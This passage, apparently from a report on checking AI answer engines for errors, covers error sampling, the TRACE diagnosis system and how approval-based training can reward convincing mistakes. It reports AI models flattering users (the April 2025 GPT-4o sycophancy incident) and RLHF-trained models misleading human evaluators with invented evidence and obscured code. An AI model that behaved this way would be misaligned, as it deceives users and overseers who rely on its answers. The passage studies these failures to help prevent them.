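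To catch these shared errors, someone has to establish the answer without the engine's help, ideally before the engine is asked. In the HealthBench criteria for some questions, for example, physicians had written down a specific false or potentially harmful claim to watch for, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions contained harmful content of that kind. The physicians could do this because they knew which mistakes to expect. A prepared test is little help in finding mistakes that its writers didn't think of. Its answers also go out of date, and a public test may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

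Experts can investigate new questions, but like the members of a paid panel, they should answer before seeing the engine's reply. In research from Lille University Hospital in France, 44% of trainee doctors trusted the AI-generated name of a non-existent disease (山下, 2026, *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用*). Answering first protects experts from the engine's mistakes, but not from those in their textbooks. Two experts who trained at the same time may give the same outdated answer, just as two models can.

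Primary records can settle some of those cases. In the mirror question, the original studies show that the dolphins came first, no matter how many later pages name the elephants. For other claims, the record might be a medicine's official product information, a company register or the sign on the library door. Tracing a fact back to whoever first observed or decided it is slow, and official records can be wrong or out of date. Many claims, such as which of two treatments suits a patient better, have no single record that settles them.

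As with the grader's flags, the random sample for these deeper checks has to include answers that nobody has questioned.

### Looking in the right places, and looking again

Systematic errors tend to cluster, so sampling each topic and language separately, as for rare but dangerous questions, can reveal them. Suppose an engine is wrong on 4% of all questions but on 30% of those about Scottish tenancy law, which make up 0.1% of its traffic. Checking 50 answers on that subject would turn up about 15 errors, enough to show a problem.

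Choosing the groups is the difficult part. Checking 50 answers in each of 200 groups would take 10,000 checks and cost about $83,000 at the $50 an hour used earlier. If the operator tested each group for an unusually high error rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, it would get about ten false alarms even if every group had the same true error rate. It should therefore draw a second sample from any group whose error rate looks unusually high.

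Asking the same question in several languages can find some errors with less work. If the engine gives a treaty's date as 1648 in English and 1658 in Spanish, at least one answer is wrong. The comparison misses errors that have spread to both languages. Some differences are also legitimate, since a question about tax may refer to different countries' rules depending on the language.

Comparing answers over time works similarly. A sudden change in an answer when the facts haven't changed suggests a fault in retrieval or in a new model. But an engine that has said 8 pm every week for two years looks stable, and the warning sign then is that its answer stayed the same when the facts changed.

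For scheduled changes, an operator can test this directly. If a tax threshold changes on 6 April, the operator can ask the engine the same questions before and after that date and record how many days each answer takes to show the new figure. It can also search its log for earlier answers that relied on the old figure and check whether the engine still gives them. Unscheduled changes are harder, because the operator first has to learn of them. It could phone 200 randomly chosen libraries and compare their Sunday hours with the engine's answers. If 30 didn't match, the operator would know that roughly 15% of its answers about library hours were wrong, but not which of the libraries it hadn't phoned were affected.

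## Using feedback to correct the system without training it to please

Suppose the town library is one of the 30 whose hours didn't match. A librarian confirms by phone that it closes at 5 pm on Sundays, but the engine still answers 8 pm. The operator can use the correction to fix whatever produced the wrong answer, or it can train the model on users' reactions. Training on reactions is easier to automate because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and follow-up messages arrive in large numbers, but the model may then learn to please users who can't tell whether its answers are right.

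### Following one error to its cause

The operator starts by asking the question again several times, because answers vary between attempts. If the engine gives the wrong time in 30% of attempts, there is about a one-in-three chance that three repeats will all be correct, and an engineer who stopped there would close the case too early. The engineer can also feed the saved passages to the model again to see whether it still writes 8 pm.

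To locate the faulty step, the engineer replaces one step's output with correct material and reruns the later steps. If the model correctly writes 5 pm when given the library's recent notice, it can read the notice, and the fault is probably in an earlier step.

| What the engineer finds | Faulty step | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The engine searched for a library in another town | Splitting the question | An instruction to keep the place name in every search |
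| The notice is online, but the engine didn't retrieve it | Retrieval | Add the notice to the index |
| The engine retrieved both pages and followed the old one | Choice of source | A rule that prefers the newer page on the same website |
| The engine retrieved only the notice and wrote 8 pm | Writing | A new instruction, or training if the mistake is common |
| The only page online is wrong | The source itself | Ask the library to correct it, and warn users until it does |

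Removing the old page from the index takes little work but corrects answers about only one library. A rule that prefers newer pages could correct answers about hundreds, but the newest page might be a notice about Christmas Eve hours. Training is the slowest repair and can change answers on any subject. It is also a poor way to store a closing time, because the library may change it again next year. Training makes more sense for a general skill, such as noticing that two pages give different dates.

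Next, the operator looks for other answers that used the old page or one of its copies. Other libraries may also have an old page that conflicts with a new notice, so the engineer can search the log for answers that relied on an undated page when the same website had a newer one.

The retest needs fresh questions, because a rule designed around 30 known errors will do well on those 30. Suppose the operator phones another 200 randomly chosen libraries after the repair and finds 12 wrong answers. The error rate has fallen from 15% to 6%, and the margin on that difference is about 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. To find mistakes the rule has caused, the operator can run the old and new versions on 100,000 logged questions and compare which pages they select. If the rule changes the selection for 300 questions, reviewers need to check only those 300.

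Finally, the operator has to decide whether to tell people who saw the wrong answer. Correcting opening hours can save a wasted trip for someone who asked about next Sunday, but it is too late for someone who asked about last Sunday. If the answer wrongly said two medicines were safe to take together, a warning could matter months later, because the patient may still be taking them. The operator can reach only users it can identify, and a list of people who asked about particular medicines is sensitive. For minor errors, a correction in the saved conversation may be enough, because users who get a message about every wrong opening hour may ignore the one about their medicine.

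### TRACE

Software can do part of this work. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an Amazon system that looks for dissatisfied users of AI agents inside companies and traces their complaints to a cause.

In their worked example, a clerk asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent follows a written procedure from January 2024, which requires extra review only above $50,000. A policy from October 2024 lowered the limit to $25,000, but nobody updated the procedure. The agent's tools all work properly. The database returns a field showing that the purchasing department hasn't approved the order, but the agent ignores it because the procedure doesn't mention that field. Internal auditors later object to the payment, and the clerk comes back to complain.

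TRACE's detector flags the complaint. A diagnosing model then reads the agent's steps backwards from the reply, looking for the earliest one that conflicts with what the clerk says should have happened. It identifies the procedure as the cause and the ignored database field as a consequence. A recommending model checks this diagnosis by opening the procedure and searching for an authoritative source. It finds the October policy and drafts an update for a person to approve.

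The researchers tested TRACE on 60 invented conversations with a planted fault and 15 without one. It detected every dissatisfied user, but so did a plain prompt asking whether the user was dissatisfied. It identified the faulty step in 72.7% of cases and proposed the right kind of change to the right file in 82%. The second figure can be higher because the recommending model sometimes proposes the right change despite a wrong diagnosis. The 72.7% doesn't match a whole number of conversations out of 60, so it may leave some out (40 out of 55 would fit) or average several runs. On ten of the more complex conversations, TRACE found the faulty step only 40% of the time.

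For faults in the knowledge base, TRACE chose correctly between adding missing information and updating old information 83% of the time when it opened the files, compared with 33% when it relied on the diagnosis alone.

Zhao and colleagues call the 82% "fix effectiveness", but they compared the proposed fixes with known answers rather than applying them and rerunning the agent. The planted faults also had a correct answer to find, whereas the library's new hours might be posted only on the door. The clerk complained only because an auditor had noticed the error. An operator could avoid relying on users to notice errors by starting the same diagnosis from errors that reviewers found in a random sample.

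### How approval can reward a convincing error

TRACE changes the material an agent reads, whereas training on user reactions changes the model itself. The developer has the model write replies, gives each one a score called a reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements, because people can't rate every reply.

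Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. A correct answer says that they usually are, but not for people with kidney disease, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A wrong answer says "Yes, they are safe together." In this example, 70% of users approve of the correct answer, since some find it fussy. Of the users who believe the wrong answer, 80% approve of it, and users who notice the error never do.

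| | Correct answer | Wrong answer, 5% notice | Wrong answer, 40% notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from users who see no error | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Average approval | 70% | 76% | 48% |

If *a* is the approval rate for the correct answer and *b* the rate for the wrong one among people who believe it, the wrong answer earns more reward whenever the notice rate *n* is low enough:

*n* < 1 − *a*/*b*

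Here the threshold is 12.5%, so approval would favour the truth at the 40% assumed earlier for football scores, but the error at the 5% assumed for drug interactions.

A gap of six points may look harmless, but training can amplify it. In a standard mathematical description of RLHF, the odds of the wrong answer change like this:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The number β sets how closely training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose the model originally gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. With a gap of 0.06 and a β of 0.02, training raises the odds of the wrong answer about twentyfold, so the model gives it 69% of the time. Average approval rises from 70.6% to 74.1%, and an operator that tracked only satisfaction would record an improvement. With a notice rate of 40%, the same training would almost eliminate the wrong answer.

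*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies that the original model would write. The effect depends on which replies the reward favours, so approval isn't necessarily harmful in every case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings were therefore probably one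 cause among several.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the update's sycophancy. The company tried the update on a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the product. The results looked good, but the new reward also used those ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on a test that measured approval. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well.

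OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. This was the quickest repair available, but it only reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with flattery that users later regret, but it would do little about mistakes they never discover. The company's other planned change, to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, is more relevant to correctness. Until then, it had used hallucination tests mainly to track progress.

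Some of the sycophancy might have occurred even without the thumbs feedback. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of users had made the problem worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later found evidence for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

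### Ratings from people who adopted false beliefs

The GPT-4o incident mainly concerned tone and emotional support. *Who's in Charge?* is more relevant to correctness, because it examined how Claude users rated conversations that could distort their view of reality. The researchers also looked for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI, and they call all three kinds potentially disempowering. In general use, severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

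Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. When that harm seemed to have become real, ratings were still above average if users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't fit their values. Users in the second group often expressed regret. Approval fell when people recognised that something had gone wrong, which fits the arithmetic of the notice rate.

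The ratings can't show what all users prefer. People chose whether to rate, and the researchers warn that the rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and the data don't show how the same user would have rated a more accurate reply.

A reward designed more carefully than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may avoid part of the problem. Anthropic had trained a model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and the researchers had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its choices didn't substantially change the share of such answers, so the model didn't favor them as much as the user ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

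### Experiments on persuasion

If training for approval rewards convincing errors, people should find a model's wrong answers harder to reject after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reading questions and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

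| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, so they weren't being lazy.

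These figures are now much weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the training software had cut the reading passages short. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check whether it was true.

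Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training set-ups with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That pattern also didn't appear when they cut the passages again, although the newer model learned little, so the missing text may not explain the whole original result. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

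This is a serious objection for ordinary RLHF, where developers can give raters the relevant material. It may matter less for an answer engine that learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who doesn't open the links resembles a judge who never saw the passage, and an engine that retrieved the wrong page resembles a model that received too little of the passage. The flawed experiment may therefore represent answer engines better than it represents ordinary RLHF, its intended subject, though its percentages still don't apply to them. Chandna and colleagues themselves distinguish users from paid raters, and accept that optimising for user feedback has already created incentives to mislead in real products.

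Later work also weakens the idea that sycophancy begins with approval training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the test closest to factual accuracy, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, preference training lowered the score for two of the three models. These models learned from published datasets instead of ratings from users of a live product, so the result doesn't rule out that such ratings increase sycophancy. It does mean that an operator can't expect to remove sycophancy just by ignoring user ratings.

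Who gives the judgement also matters. In three collections of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred reply was only slightly more agreeable on average, and that agreement was often deserved because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable reply.

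### What conversations can teach

Despite these risks, discarding users' feedback would also lose facts that the model lacks. The dispute is over whether a model can learn from those facts.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had criticised, either using the criticism or from scratch, and trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten replies at a time. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, models trained on rewrites that used the criticism scored better than those trained on from-scratch rewrites in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they scored worse in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. Encouraging replies that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints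 also gave mixed results.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. On real conversations, a small model fixed 53% of the problems when it had the user's feedback and 26% without it. They attribute earlier disappointing results to automated graders, which often rated the uncorrected reply higher. The same flaw could affect the training results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, but nobody has tested this by having people grade the same trained models.

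The studies disagree partly because they tested different tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a model the complaint and asked it to fix the reply. Liu and colleagues trained a model on past complaints and tested it on questions from other people. The request for vegan pasta helps a model fix that one reply but would mislead it about other people's recipes, and the optimistic study had removed such requests before its test. Systems can also improve without retraining. Zhao and colleagues cite Agentic Context Engineering, a method that updates an agent's written guidance from its successes and failures, as raising benchmark performance by more than 10%.

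### Checking a correction before using it

An operator that wants accuracy should therefore filter for factual corrections and confirm each one before the system learns from it. If 10,000 negative messages had the same mix of causes as those in UXBench, about 1,100 would concern a factual error. After software had picked those out, checking them at ten minutes each would cost about $9,000. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation because users' corrections can be wrong, as when a user insists on the old closing time.

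The correction depends on the kind of error. If a closing time was wrong, the operator should put the confirmed time in the index, with the date it was checked. If many confirmed errors have the same cause, such as ignoring warnings about kidney disease, the operator can use them as training examples but should keep some out of training as a test. The training data should also include correct replies that users disliked, labelled as correct. Otherwise, the model may learn to drop the kidney disease warning because people find it fussy.

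Complaints alone still can't supply the most important examples, the wrong answers that people liked. In the medicine question, the wrong answer received an average reward of 0.76 and the correct one 0.70. If the operator subtracts 1 for every complaint, but only 5% of users notice the error and 10% of those report it, the wrong answer loses only 0.005 on average and stays ahead. If reviewers instead check a random 10% of the training answers, and the operator subtracts 1 for each error they confirm, the wrong answer's average reward drops to 0.66. The same training would then reduce its share from 10% to about 1.5%.

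This works only if the reviewers recognise the error. If they catch half of the wrong answers they check, the reward is 0.71, and the model still learns to prefer the error. The operator could check more answers, but that wouldn't help with an error that every reviewer misses. For errors the reviewers can recognise, a stricter rule is to give no reward to any answer that fails the check, however many people liked it. The operator can then use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to choose between answers that pass, such as a short and a long warning about kidney disease.
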